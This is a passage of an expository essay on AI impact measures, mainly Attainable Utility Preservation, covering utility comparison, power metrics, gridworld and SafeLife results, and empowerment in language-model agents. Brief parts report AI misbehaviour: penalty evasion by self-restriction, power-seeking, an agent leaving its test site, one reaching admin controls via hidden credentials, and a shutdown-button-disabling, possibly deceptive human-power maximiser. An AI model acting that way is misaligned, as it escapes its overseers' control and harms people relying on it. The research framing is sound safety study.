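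Stuart Armstrong's objection applies to AUP more broadly. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can lower its measured ability and so avoid the penalty while still getting what it wants. Turner largely agreed and thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution.

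## Comparing impact between agents

When the footbridge collapsed, the walker lost 5.28 of attainable utility and the swimmer lost 0.81. We can conclude from these figures that the collapse mattered more to the walker only if both agents measure reward on the same scale, which their behaviour cannot confirm.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

The unit and zero point of a reward function are arbitrary, which is why AUP needs a scale for its penalty. If we multiply every reward by a positive number $c$ and add a constant $b$ at every step, attainable utility changes as follows:

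$$V^*_{cR+b}(s) = c\,V^*_R(s) + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The value of every other plan changes in the same way, so the best plan is still the best, but the attainable utilities are different. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a theorem that two different reward functions never have the same optimal value function. Attainable utility therefore always depends on the choice of scale, even when behaviour doesn't.

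Suppose we multiply the swimmer's rewards by 10. The swimmer still uses the bridge when there is one and swims when there isn't, but the collapse now lowers its attainable utility by 8.1, from 81 to 72.9. This is a larger loss than the walker's.

We might try comparing percentages instead. The walker lost 65% of its attainable utility and the swimmer 10%, and multiplying the rewards doesn't affect these figures. But adding a constant does. If the walker gets an extra 10 at every step wherever it is, its attainable utility falls from 108.10 to 102.82, a loss of about 5%. (The extra reward leaves its behaviour unchanged only because the task never ends. If the task ended on arrival, the walker would have a reason to dawdle.)

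| Measure | Walker's loss | Swimmer's loss | Who lost more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 5.28 | 0.81 | Walker |
| Swimmer's rewards multiplied by 10 | 5.28 | 8.10 | Swimmer |
| Percentages, original rewards | 65% | 10% | Walker |
| Percentages, 10 per step added for the walker | 4.9% | 10% | Swimmer |

### Normalising by the best and worst outcomes

Another method sets the worst outcome an agent could bring about to 0 and the best to 1. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes this for people's preferences. For the agents at the river, it means dividing each loss by the agent's range:

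$$\text{normalised loss} = \frac{V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{worst}}}.$$

The walker's best outcome was to cross by the bridge, worth 8.10, and its worst is never to cross, worth 0. Adding 10 to the reward at each step raises these values to 108.10 and 100, so the range is still 8.10 and the normalised loss is still 65%. The swimmer's normalised loss is 10% on any scale.

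The walker's position after the collapse has a normalised value of 0.35, so the walker would be indifferent between walking upstream and taking a gamble with a 35% chance of crossing as quickly as before and a 65% chance of never crossing.

However, the range depends on how strong the agent is. A walker at a tenth of the normal speed lost only 1.22 in the collapse, less than a quarter of what the normal walker lost. But this was almost everything it could have had, so its normalised loss is nearly 100%. The agent that can't move has a range of zero, so its normalised loss is zero divided by zero.

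The range also depends on options unrelated to the bridge. Suppose there is a disused well beside the path. For the walker, being stuck in it would be worth −10 per step, or −100 in total, while for the swimmer it would be no worse than being stuck on the bank. Neither would ever jump in, but the well increases the walker's range from 8.1 to 108.1 and reduces its normalised loss to 4.9%, less than the swimmer's.

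Dhillon and Mertens accept this kind of dependence in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). Their theory normalises each person's utility to run from 0 to 1. They argue that if people's preferences are all we know, we can judge how strongly someone prefers one thing to another only by bringing in other alternatives.

We could avoid the problem by using the same range for everyone, such as 0 for never crossing and 10 for being across already. The normal walker would then lose 53%, the slow walker 12% and the swimmer 8%, the same ranking as with the original numbers. But this assumes that crossing is equally important to all three, when we were trying to find out whether it is.

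The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if well-being consists in satisfying preferences, the only way to compare it between people is to set everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0. He considered this rule unfair and concluded that well-being must be something else. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disputes that it is the only way. In the river example, if one person wants to cross to reach a hospital and another wants to see the view, and neither has anything else at stake, both score 1 for crossing and 0 for being stuck, which someone might find unfair.

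### The debate in economics

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons suggested that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another. He thought nobody could ever discover the difference if that mind were more sensitive to everything by the same factor. We made a similar change to the swimmer when we multiplied its rewards by 10. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that there is no way to compare two people's satisfactions, and his view became the orthodox one in economics.

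*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) separates comparisons of how well off people are from comparisons of how much they gain or lose. A comparison is meaningful only if it stays true under every change of scale that we regard as making no real difference. If we can rescale each person's utility separately, neither kind of comparison is meaningful. If we must multiply everyone's utility by the same number but can add a different constant for each person, we can compare gains and losses but not levels. We could then say that the walker lost more than the swimmer, but not which of them is now worse off.

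List argues that even ideal evidence about people's choices, faces and brains would not settle how their utilities compare. He still leaves room for comparison, using an analogy with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a speaker who says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. We cannot determine by watching the speaker whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", but translators manage by following conventions. Similarly, we could assume that some observable sign, such as a facial expression, corresponds to the same amount of utility in everyone.

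Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends the everyday practice of comparing people's utilities, as when someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi proposes that a single function could give anyone's utility from their circumstances and their psychological characteristics, such as upbringing and tastes. Our estimates of this function are poor, especially for people from very different backgrounds, but the comparisons can still be meaningful even when they are mistaken.

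This seems a good defence of comparisons between friends, who share much of their psychology. It is much weaker for a human and a Pebblehoarder, and it may not apply at all to a simple program. A programmer can multiply the program's rewards by 10 by editing one line, and there may be no fact beyond those rewards about how much the bridge matters to the program.

Measuring each individual more precisely would not help. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual preferences into a group ranking can satisfy a few modest conditions. Sen (1999) explained in his Nobel lecture that the result still holds if we know exactly how strong each person's preferences are relative to their other preferences, but not if we can compare different people's levels of well-being, even without exact numbers. Similarly, designers who wanted an AI to limit its total impact on a town could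 know every resident's attainable utility exactly and still have no way to add up the losses.

### Averaging over many goals

Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different values would recognise as worth having. Turner's concept of power is similar, since it averages attainable utility over many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as

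$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step, which would otherwise grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

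Suppose the household robot is in the kitchen, can't go outside, and could have any goal that gives each room its own random reward between 0 and 1. It can reach the hall or the study in one step, so it can settle in whichever of the three rooms has the highest reward. That reward is 3/4 on average, which is the robot's power. If the study door jams, it has only two rooms to choose from and its power falls to 2/3. If the hall door jams as well, its power falls to 1/2.

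Once we choose a distribution, every agent faces the same goals with the same rewards, so we can no longer rescale one agent's numbers without rescaling the others'. A robot that could break down the study door without delay would keep its power of 3/4. We can therefore say that the jam reduced the first robot's power by 1/12 of a unit and didn't change the second robot's.

The remaining difficulty is choosing the distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that power is sensitive to this choice. If $\mathcal D$ contains only the goal of being in a certain dead end, an agent has the most power in that dead end. The scale of each goal matters too. If 99 goals have rewards of up to 1 and another has rewards of up to 1,000, the last goal could count for about ten times as much as all the others combined.

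The result also depends on how we divide the world into states. If we count ten spots in the study instead of one room, and the robot can reach any of them in one step, its power is 12/13 before the door jams and 2/3 afterwards. This loss is about three times as large as when we counted the study as one room, although the house and the robot are the same. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* avoids identifying goals with single states, partly because such goals would not work well if the AI's model of the world became more detailed.

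That paper also combines goals differently and measures power in bits. Someone who can reliably achieve whichever they choose of $k$ separate goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so eight goals give three bits. Losing half of one's options always removes one bit, whether they fall from 16 to 8 or from 2 to 1. On Turner's measure, with random rewards as above, the second loss is about three times as large as the first (0.167 against 0.052). Both measures are reasonable, but the person with few options loses more only on Turner's.

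In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) reports a related objection by Arrow. Arrow argues that combining factors such as health, wealth and freedom into a single index of quality of life replaces the problem of comparing people with the equally difficult problem of justifying the weights. Comparing agents by weighting their goals raises the same problem.

### Comparisons that hold for most distributions

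Turner and colleagues depend less on a particular distribution by asking which comparisons hold for most distributions. Suppose an agent on a landing can go down to a cellar, where it will be stuck, or up to a floor with two rooms, where it can stay in either room or move between them. Its goal is to be in one of these three places. The agent has more power upstairs if its goal is either of the two upstairs rooms, and more power in the cellar only if its goal is the cellar, so upstairs gives it more power for two of the three goals.

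We can generalise this by taking any distribution and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state is better under at least as many reassignments as the second. This is useful because it doesn't require us to specify the distribution. But it counts every reassignment equally, although some goals are much more likely than others. It also compares two positions of a single agent rather than the losses of two different agents.

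Some comparisons between agents hold for every distribution over goals. The flyer can do everything the swimmer can, so if both plan perfectly, the flyer has at least as much power. This doesn't tell us which of them an event will harm more, because the flyer may also have more to lose.

### When agents share a world

Suppose two walkers are stranded after the collapse and find a one-seat boat that can cross the river in 3 steps but can't return. Each walker has an attainable utility of 7.29 if the other leaves the boat alone. If the boat then drifts away, each must take the detour, worth 2.82, and loses 4.47. The two losses add up to 8.94, but only one walker could have used the boat, so together they could have lost at most 4.47.

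If each walker had instead expected the other to take the boat first, neither would have lost anything when the boat drifted away. Even when both walkers have the same goal and we measure their losses on the same scale, we can't calculate either walker's loss without assuming what the other will do.

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project supervised by Turner, makes this assumption explicit. Suppose your team is working on a project. You can achieve the most if your colleagues carry out all your wishes, and the least if they sabotage you. Usually they will do something in between. Stavrianos fixes everyone's strategy and defines player $i$'s power as

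$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{R_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\sigma}\big[R_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\Big],$$

where $a_i$ is the player's own action, $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions, and $\sigma$ is the set of strategies. In words, it is how well the player could do, on average over possible goals, if everyone else stuck to their strategy.

For example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first gets 1 point if the choices match, and the second gets 1 point if they differ.

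| Strategies | First player's power | Second player's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First always chooses heads, second chooses at random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the top row, either player could be certain of winning, given what the other is doing, but they can't both win. When the second player starts choosing at random, its own power stays at 1, because it could still beat an opponent that always chooses heads. The first player's power falls from 1 to 0.5, because its opponent is no longer predictable. The second player has had an impact of −0.5 on the first by changing only its own strategy.

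Stavrianos proves that whenever the players' rewards add up to a constant, their total power is at least that constant. It equals the constant only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Stavrianos and Turner take this to mean that power becomes scarcer as competing agents improve. One commenter found this obvious, since better opponents leave you less room to get what you want. Turner replied that he had not believed the theorem at first because he had expected total power always to be constant. The commenter also pointed out that using the definition requires knowing what everyone else will do, which is itself a difficult problem.

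One agent can gain power without another losing it. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* places games where the players' rewards add up to a constant at one extreme and games where every player receives the same reward at the other. When players share the same reward, power is not scarce in the same way. If the walkers belong to a rescue team and care only that one of them crosses, the boat helps both equally, whoever takes it.

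An agent's impact also depends on what others do. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, a related post, considers several players who each flip a coin. If everyone's reward is the total number of heads, a player who gets heads adds 1 to it regardless of the other coins. If everyone wins only when the number of heads is odd, and the others flip fair coins, a player's choice of heads or tails doesn't change the chance of winning, although the group could win every time by coordinating. The post describes the hope of finding an exchange rate at which players could trade impact on one another's rewards, but does not provide one.

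People increasingly act through AI assistants, which makes their abilities depend on others in another way. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who each delegate to a machine that interacts with the other people's machines. An assistant may fail to act on its owner's preferences, or the assistants may fail to work well together. Both failures reduce the owner's attainable utility, but a better assistant might fix only the first. The paper therefore separates whether preferences align from how capable the players are.

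### Comparisons that survive

We can compare how much two events affect the same agent. If a storm had delayed the walker by one step, the walker would have lost 0.81, so the collapse was 6.5 times as bad for it as the storm would have been. Adding a constant to the walker's rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change this ratio, because the constant cancels out of each loss and the multiplier scales both losses equally.

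Defining impact as change in attainable utility works only if the agent's goal and scale stay the same. Voorhoeve describes Paul, an artist who considers becoming a successful banker with a banker's values. As an artist, he rates that life 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If he actually became that banker, he might rate it 1. His attainable utility would seem to rise even if his prospects were the same ones he had considered poor as an artist.

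We can also use the same scale to compare different agents that have the same goal, as in the river example. Designers might arrange this by giving several robots the same planning program and different tools. Training several AI systems with the same reward function is not enough to give them the same goal. On his own website, Turner later added a warning to Stavrianos's post that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception, because in practice rewards shape a system during training and don't specify its goals.

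Other comparisons hold on any utility scale. The walker lost some attainable utility and the flyer lost none, so the walker lost more. Multiplying either agent's utility by a positive number or adding a constant can't change that. Similarly, if one agent gains from an event and another loses, rescaling can't change which one gained.

We can make more comparisons if we know roughly how the agents' utility scales are related. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, argued that there is a continuum between full comparability of people's welfare and none. For example, we can be confident that the other Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than the emperor Nero gained, even if we can't match up everyone's utilities exactly. Pivato explains that Sen allowed a range of possible weights on different people's utilities and accepted only the rankings that hold for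 every weighting in that range.

At the river, the walker lost more than the swimmer as long as one unit of the swimmer's reward is worth less than 6.5 units of the walker's. If we are confident that the scales differ by a factor of five at most, we can say the collapse mattered more to the walker. The normal walker and the half-speed walker are much harder to compare because their losses, 5.28 and 5.76, are so close. If one unit of the normal walker's reward might be worth 10% more than one unit of the half-speed walker's, we can't say which lost more.

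## Using an AI's own ability as a stand-in for human ability

When designers ask an AI to keep its impact low, they mostly mean its impact on people, but AUP measures the AI's impact on itself. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner considered measuring impact by what humanity can attain, but he judged that this would be complicated and used the AI's own attainable utility as a proxy. He thought the proxy also led to better behaviour.

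### The case for the proxy

An AI that learns from reward already estimates how much reward it can get, so designers can calculate the penalty without describing human values. Turner pointed out, in a discussion headed *Human values are complicated and fragile*, that we can also track changes in an AI's attainable utility without locating a human in its environment.

The proxy also relies on a link between the AI's gains and our losses. Money, computers and safety from being switched off help with almost any goal. Agents that want very different things may therefore compete for them, and an AI could take them from us without aiming to harm us. Turner's version of this idea, the catastrophic convergence conjecture, holds that if an AI's goal isn't aligned with what we want, the best plan for achieving it will tend to be catastrophic because the plan involves seeking power. If the conjecture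 is true, designers can prevent most catastrophes by removing the AI's incentive to gain power, whatever people value.

*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* calls a reward function aligned if all its optimal policies do what we want, counting only policies that remain optimal as the agent cares more about the future. It also lists exceptions to the conjecture. A reward function whose only optimal policy is to do nothing is unaligned but harmless. A reward function that directly rewards hurting people has a catastrophic optimal policy, but not because of power.

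One reader objected to Turner's wording, which seems to imply that most unaligned goals lead to catastrophe. Turner meant the narrower claim that when a goal that isn't simply evil has a catastrophic optimal policy, the cause is power-seeking. The proxy needs only that claim, since a limit on power protects us from catastrophes that depend on gaining power.

Even the narrower claim is a conjecture. Turner and others have proved theorems about when optimal agents seek power, but Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, sets out five challenges to such theorems and argues that they apply to Turner's. The conjecture also concerns only catastrophes, so it gives no reason to expect an AI to avoid smaller harms, such as destroying a footbridge. For those, the proxy depends on the different assumption that whatever reduces our abilities also reduces the AI's.

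### Where a difference in strength breaks the proxy

Suppose an AI on the river bank can demolish the nearby footbridge in one step, and its only auxiliary goal is to be on the far bank. AUP compares demolishing the bridge with idling for one step. The table shows the result for four AIs with different abilities. The AI that can't move might be a computer wired to the demolition charges.

| AI | Action value if it idles | Action value if it demolishes | Scaled penalty | Loss to a person who walks |
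|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot move | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 5.28 |
| Walks | 7.29 | 2.54 | 0.65 | 5.28 |
| Swims | 7.29 | 6.56 | 0.10 | 5.28 |
| Flies | 8.10 | 8.10 | 0 | 5.28 |

The proxy works well for the AI that walks, because it depends on the bridge in the same way as the person. If the designers give that AI wings, it has no use for the bridge, so its penalty disappears while the damage stays the same. This happens even if the AI can't repair the bridge and has no wish to gain power. An AI could also have no use for much else that people depend on, since a computer doesn't drink water or eat crops.

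Turner's best answer is that people can punish an AI that harms them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the townspeople would switch the flying AI off for demolishing the bridge. Its action value for demolition then falls from 8.10 to 4.05, and the scaled penalty rises from 0 to 0.5. But this protection depends on the townspeople's response, so it works only if they would notice the damage, could trace it to the AI, and could still switch the AI off.

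The proxy can also overstate the impact on people. When an AI connects to the Internet, it becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so AUP penalizes it heavily, even though nobody else has been affected at that moment. Turner accepted this, explaining that the penalty measures impact with respect to the AI itself.

This makes some sense as a precaution, because it is easier to stop an AI before it has new abilities than after it has used them. But the penalty for connecting to the internet doesn't depend on what the AI will do there. An assistant that needs a connection to book a train ticket gets the same penalty as one that needs it to steal money. A designer who lowers the penalty weight until the first assistant can book tickets also makes it easier for the second to steal.

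### Five small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds for *Conservative Agency*, released in 2019 and published at a conference in 2020. In each world, the agent could move up, down, left or right, or do nothing, for at most 20 steps.

- In Options, it had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where it could never get the crate out again.
- In Damage, it had to reach a goal without bumping into a person who was pacing back and forth.
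- In Correction, it had to leave its off-switch working.
- In Offset, it had to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and then not put the vase back.
- In Interference, it had to reach a goal without blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. The experimenters subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect, but they gave the agent no information about this penalty. Each of its 30 auxiliary goals assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of the world. The agent learned its attainable utility for each goal over 6,000 episodes, moving at random in the first 4,000.

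The main AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. The "model-free" version had no model and learned by trial and error. Turner and colleagues compared both with an ordinary agent that had no penalty, and with relative reachability, a method from Krakovna and others that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. They also changed one feature of AUP at a time.

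| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
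| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures mostly match the reasons for AUP's design. For instance, the agent that used the starting state for comparison stopped the pallet because the pallet's movement counted as a change. But the results are weaker evidence on whether attainable utility is the right thing to measure. Turner and colleagues attributed AUP's better results to its baseline and to its penalty for gains as well as losses, and they expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with those two design choices.

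More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough in Options. If an agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, it should have needed a huge number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't trap the crate". Turner and colleagues concluded that these abilities are correlated, so trapping the crate makes many goals harder at once. This is good evidence of correlation in a world with a few dozen states, where a random goal assigns a number to every possible position of the crate. In a larger world, a random goal could be about many other things.

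### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a much larger test called SafeLife. They wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP would need further research before anyone could apply it to environments with so many changing states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) attempted that research.

SafeLife is based on the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It might earn reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward. The experimenters measured side effects by how much the final green cells differed from how they would have looked without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to this score.

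Giving each state its own random reward was impractical in a world with billions of states, so the team let the agent wander at random and collect 100,000 images of its surroundings. They trained a neural network to compress each image into a single number, which became the reward for the only auxiliary goal. They trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward an agent could get. The main agent began training with the AUP penalty only after this.

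The table compares this agent with one that the team trained by the same method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | somewhat higher | 28% as much |
| Build patterns, with more green cells around | lower | 63% as much |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 111% as much | 39% as much |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% as much |

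The team also tried a simple state-based penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. It caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random new cells. They expected this, because where little changes by itself, such a penalty closely matches how the experimenters scored side effects. But the agent usually earned less reward, because the penalty also applied to harmless changes, such as moving a crate that the agent could move back. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

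*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* describes the auxiliary goal as randomly generated, but the network that defined it had been trained on images of the world. When the team used a truly random formula, the agent still avoided about half of the side effects in the task with random new cells, but it did little better than the agent without a penalty in most other tasks. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, the reverse of the gridworld results, and the team could not explain why. A penalty weight well above the usual setting made the agent stop moving.

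### What the tests left out

Neither set of experiments varied the agent's capability independently of its task. The gridworld agents all had the same five actions, and the SafeLife agents all had the same actions and saw the same 25-by-25 window. The closest comparison between a weaker and a stronger agent was between the two AUP agents in the gridworlds, one that learned by trial and error and one that planned nine steps ahead. Their results differed only in the Correction gridworld. The planner also calculated its penalty over more steps, so we can't tell how much of that difference was due to better planning.

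The experiments also contained nobody else whose attainable utility could change. The pacing person in Damage was an obstacle that disappeared on contact. To test the proxy directly, researchers could put two agents in one world, where the first can jump over walls and the second can only walk, and check whether the penalty stops the first from blocking the second's corridor.

The narrower aim of both papers is to keep the AI able to pursue the correct goal once its designers have corrected its reward function. The AI's own ability is the right thing to measure for that aim, so it doesn't matter that people can't fly. A flying AI can still carry people across the river without the bridge if its designers later tell it to. The difference between the AI's ability and people's becomes a problem when people want to cross by themselves, or when the designers never manage to correct the reward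 function.

### Varying the ability of language-model agents

More recent work does vary an agent's ability while keeping its surroundings fixed. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much control such agents have over what happens next. In this research, empowerment is the amount of information an agent's action $a$ carries about some later state $s_*$:

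$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s_* \mid s,a)}{P(s_* \mid s)}\right].$$

If an agent is equally likely to press either of two buttons, and each opens a different room, its empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons open the same room, its empowerment is 0. The calculation doesn't use a goal and is based on what the agent actually does, not on the best policy available to it.

Song and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the agent. In a small grid with movable boxes, an agent had 0.19 bits of empowerment when it reasoned step by step and 0.01 when it didn't. Removing this reasoning in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, reduced empowerment from 0.29 bits to 0.09. An agent that could remember its three previous steps had about 0.4 bits in the same puzzle, and one with no memory had about 0.3. Agents with more empowerment also tended to earn more reward.

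Another of their experiments resembles Turner's example of Internet access. They modified a shopping website so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could reach the administrator's controls. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it had a memory of one step, but never without that memory. The estimated empowerment of typing valid login details averaged 0.27 bits, against −0.09 for invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment can't. The agent received no reward for logging in, so a monitor could have used this jump to notice that it had gained access to something important.

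The measure can also mislead. One Qwen model did badly at tasks on a copy of Reddit but had a high score, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for real websites. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues had already criticised empowerment for depending too much on how one describes the available actions.

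Even a perfect estimate would describe only the AI's own ability. That ability would jump by the same amount at login whether the administrator had authorised the login or had just lost control of the shop. Song and colleagues note that their measure also leaves out an agent's indirect influence on what other agents believe and do, which is one of the main ways a language model could affect people.

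### Measuring human ability directly

We could avoid the proxy by having the AI estimate what people can attain. In a comment on TurnTrout's post on world states, riceissa objected that the AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to know whether an action has a large impact on us. An AI that lacked this understanding would either do nothing or make many mistakes. If it did understand them, designers could have it pursue those values directly, and it isn't clear what an impact measure would add.

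Matthew Barnett replied that a penalty can tolerate more error than an objective. An AI that maximises a slightly wrong version of human values might cause a catastrophe, but one that preserves our ability to achieve slightly wrong goals would probably preserve our ability to achieve the right ones too.

The footbridge shows why this is plausible. Suppose a person wants to reach a bench on the far bank, 2 steps away, but the AI thinks they want to reach a landing stage one step further on. Carrying them to the landing stage would take them to the wrong place, but an AI that only protects their ability to get there will leave the bridge alone. Losing the bridge would cut their attainable utility by 65% for either destination, from 7.29 to 2.54 for the landing stage and from 8.10 to 2.82 for the bench.

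The reply is weaker if the AI's list of goals leaves something out. If the person wanted to photograph the old bridge, protecting their ability to reach the landing stage wouldn't help if the AI replaced the old bridge with a new one. Barnett's evidence also came from *Conservative Agency*, where the agent preserved its own ability to achieve goals that weren't on its list. This suggests that the approach can still work when an AI is somewhat wrong about goals, but it doesn't cover cases where an AI is wrong about abilities, such as by assuming that people can fly.

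Turner agreed with Barnett but thought the most promising approach wouldn't require learning human values. He asked riceissa why an AI would have an incentive to harm humans catastrophically, and whether it would have the same incentive to harm Pebblehoarders. An AI that seizes every resource on a planet is bad for whoever lives there, so a method that removed its incentive to do so could protect both humans and Pebblehoarders.

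### What people believe and what is true

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, raised a dilemma for anyone who wants an AI to protect human attainable utility. People choose actions that they expect to have good results, given their own picture of the world. A person maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, where $u$ is their utility function and $X$ stands for things in that picture that may not really exist. Wentworth's example was someone who believes in ghosts and wants them to be happy.

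An AI could preserve the level of $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$ that people can attain, which is how well they expect things to go, but this would give it a reason to deceive them. For example, if someone wants to please ghosts that don't exist, this measure stays high as long as they can perform rituals that seem to please the ghosts. Alternatively, the AI could preserve the attainable level of $u(X)$ itself. But nothing in the real world determines how happy the ghosts are, so it is unclear what the AI should preserve.

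For ordinary objects, the second option seems clearly better. Suppose the footbridge is rotten and will collapse under the next person to use it. Warning the walker lowers what they expect to attain, so an AI that protects expectations would keep quiet. But the warning improves what they can actually attain, because they will take the long way round and arrive safely. The difficulty remains for goals that rest on a mistake about what exists, and some of these matter a great deal to people. Religious goals are an example, if the religion is false.

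Turner accepted the dilemma and said that the mathematics wasn't yet good enough to use human attainable utility as an explicit objective. He presented AUP as a way around the problem. An AI that doesn't gain power over people would leave them free to pursue their goals, though it wouldn't aim to do so or go out of its way to help them.

### Human power as an AI's objective

Heitzig and Potham's model of how people attain goals, which predicts that someone without the code to a keypad will guess, is part of a larger proposal. They want an AI to increase human power, not just to avoid reducing it. They define a person's power in bits as

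$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta},$$

where $C_h^g(s)$ is the person's capability for goal $g$, between 0 and 1. They suggest setting $\zeta$ to 2, which gives more credit for reliable options. Choosing between two certain outcomes is then worth 1 bit, while choosing between two coin tosses is worth less.

We can apply this to the walker at the river, whose two possible goals are being on the near bank and being on the far bank. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walker's capabilities are 1 and 0.81 while the bridge stands, and 1 and 0.28 after it collapses. The walker's power falls from 0.73 bits to 0.11. An AI using this measure would register a loss of 0.62 bits even if the AI itself could fly.

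The measure also takes account of human limitations that the AI doesn't share. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that decides how many options to offer someone who makes more mistakes when there are more options. If the person's rationality is $\beta$ in a standard model of noisy choice, the best number is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. For $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is 19 options, which give the person about 2.4 bits of power. With 1,000 options their power would be −1.4 bits, because they would hardly ever get the one they wanted. An AI that judged the options by its own ability to choose would prefer to offer 1,000.

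To combine the power of several people, they use

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where a larger $\xi$ protects the least powerful more strongly. With $\xi = 1$, if two people have one bit each, nothing the AI could give one of them would make up for taking away the other's last bit. The formula settles how to compare losses between people by a moral choice that the designers make in advance.

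*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* reports an experiment in which a person in a gridworld was behind a locked door that only a robot could open. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. AUP could not have produced this behaviour by itself, because a penalty gives an AI no reason to help anyone. But the experiment had only one simulated person in a very small world, and the paper calls for tests with real people and for independent attempts to break the method.

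On Wentworth's dilemma, Heitzig and Potham use both quantities for different purposes. Their AI predicts what people will do from what they believe, but measures their power by what would really happen. This removes the AI's reason to keep quiet about the rotten bridge, but it doesn't rule out deception, since false beliefs sometimes lead to better results. Suppose two neighbours could rebuild the bridge together, but each will work only if the other has already started. The AI could increase their power by falsely telling each that the other has started. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might manipulate people's expectations of one another, and suggest an extra penalty for differences between what people expect of others and what the AI predicts.

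Heitzig and Potham's AI would also respond differently from an AUP agent to being switched off. AUP penalises an AI for escaping a shutdown. An AI that maximises human power counts its own help as part of what people can do, so in their analysis it usually disables a button that would destroy it, since people would lose that help for good. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless it expects people to press the button too often or they depend too heavily on the AI. This gives some support to Turner's view that using the AI's own ability as a proxy can lead to better behaviour than using human ability itself.

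Barnett's argument about tolerance for error doesn't apply to this proposal, because human power is the objective rather than a penalty. An AI that maximized a slightly wrong measure of human power could neglect whatever the measure left out. Heitzig and Potham limit this risk by having the AI choose better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. They also mention using the measure as a constraint, so that the AI would pursue some other task without letting human power fall. That would be closer to AUP, but with human abilities in place of the AI's own.

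### Irrelevant physical detail

AUP can count the loss of the bridge as an impact even when the AI can fly, if the auxiliary goals are random. Suppose each auxiliary goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every combination of the AI's position (near bank or far bank) and the bridge's condition (standing or demolished). While the bridge stands, the AI can reach all four combinations, and the best of them is worth 0.8 per step on average. Once the AI has demolished the bridge, which it can't rebuild, it can reach only two, and the average falls to 0.67.

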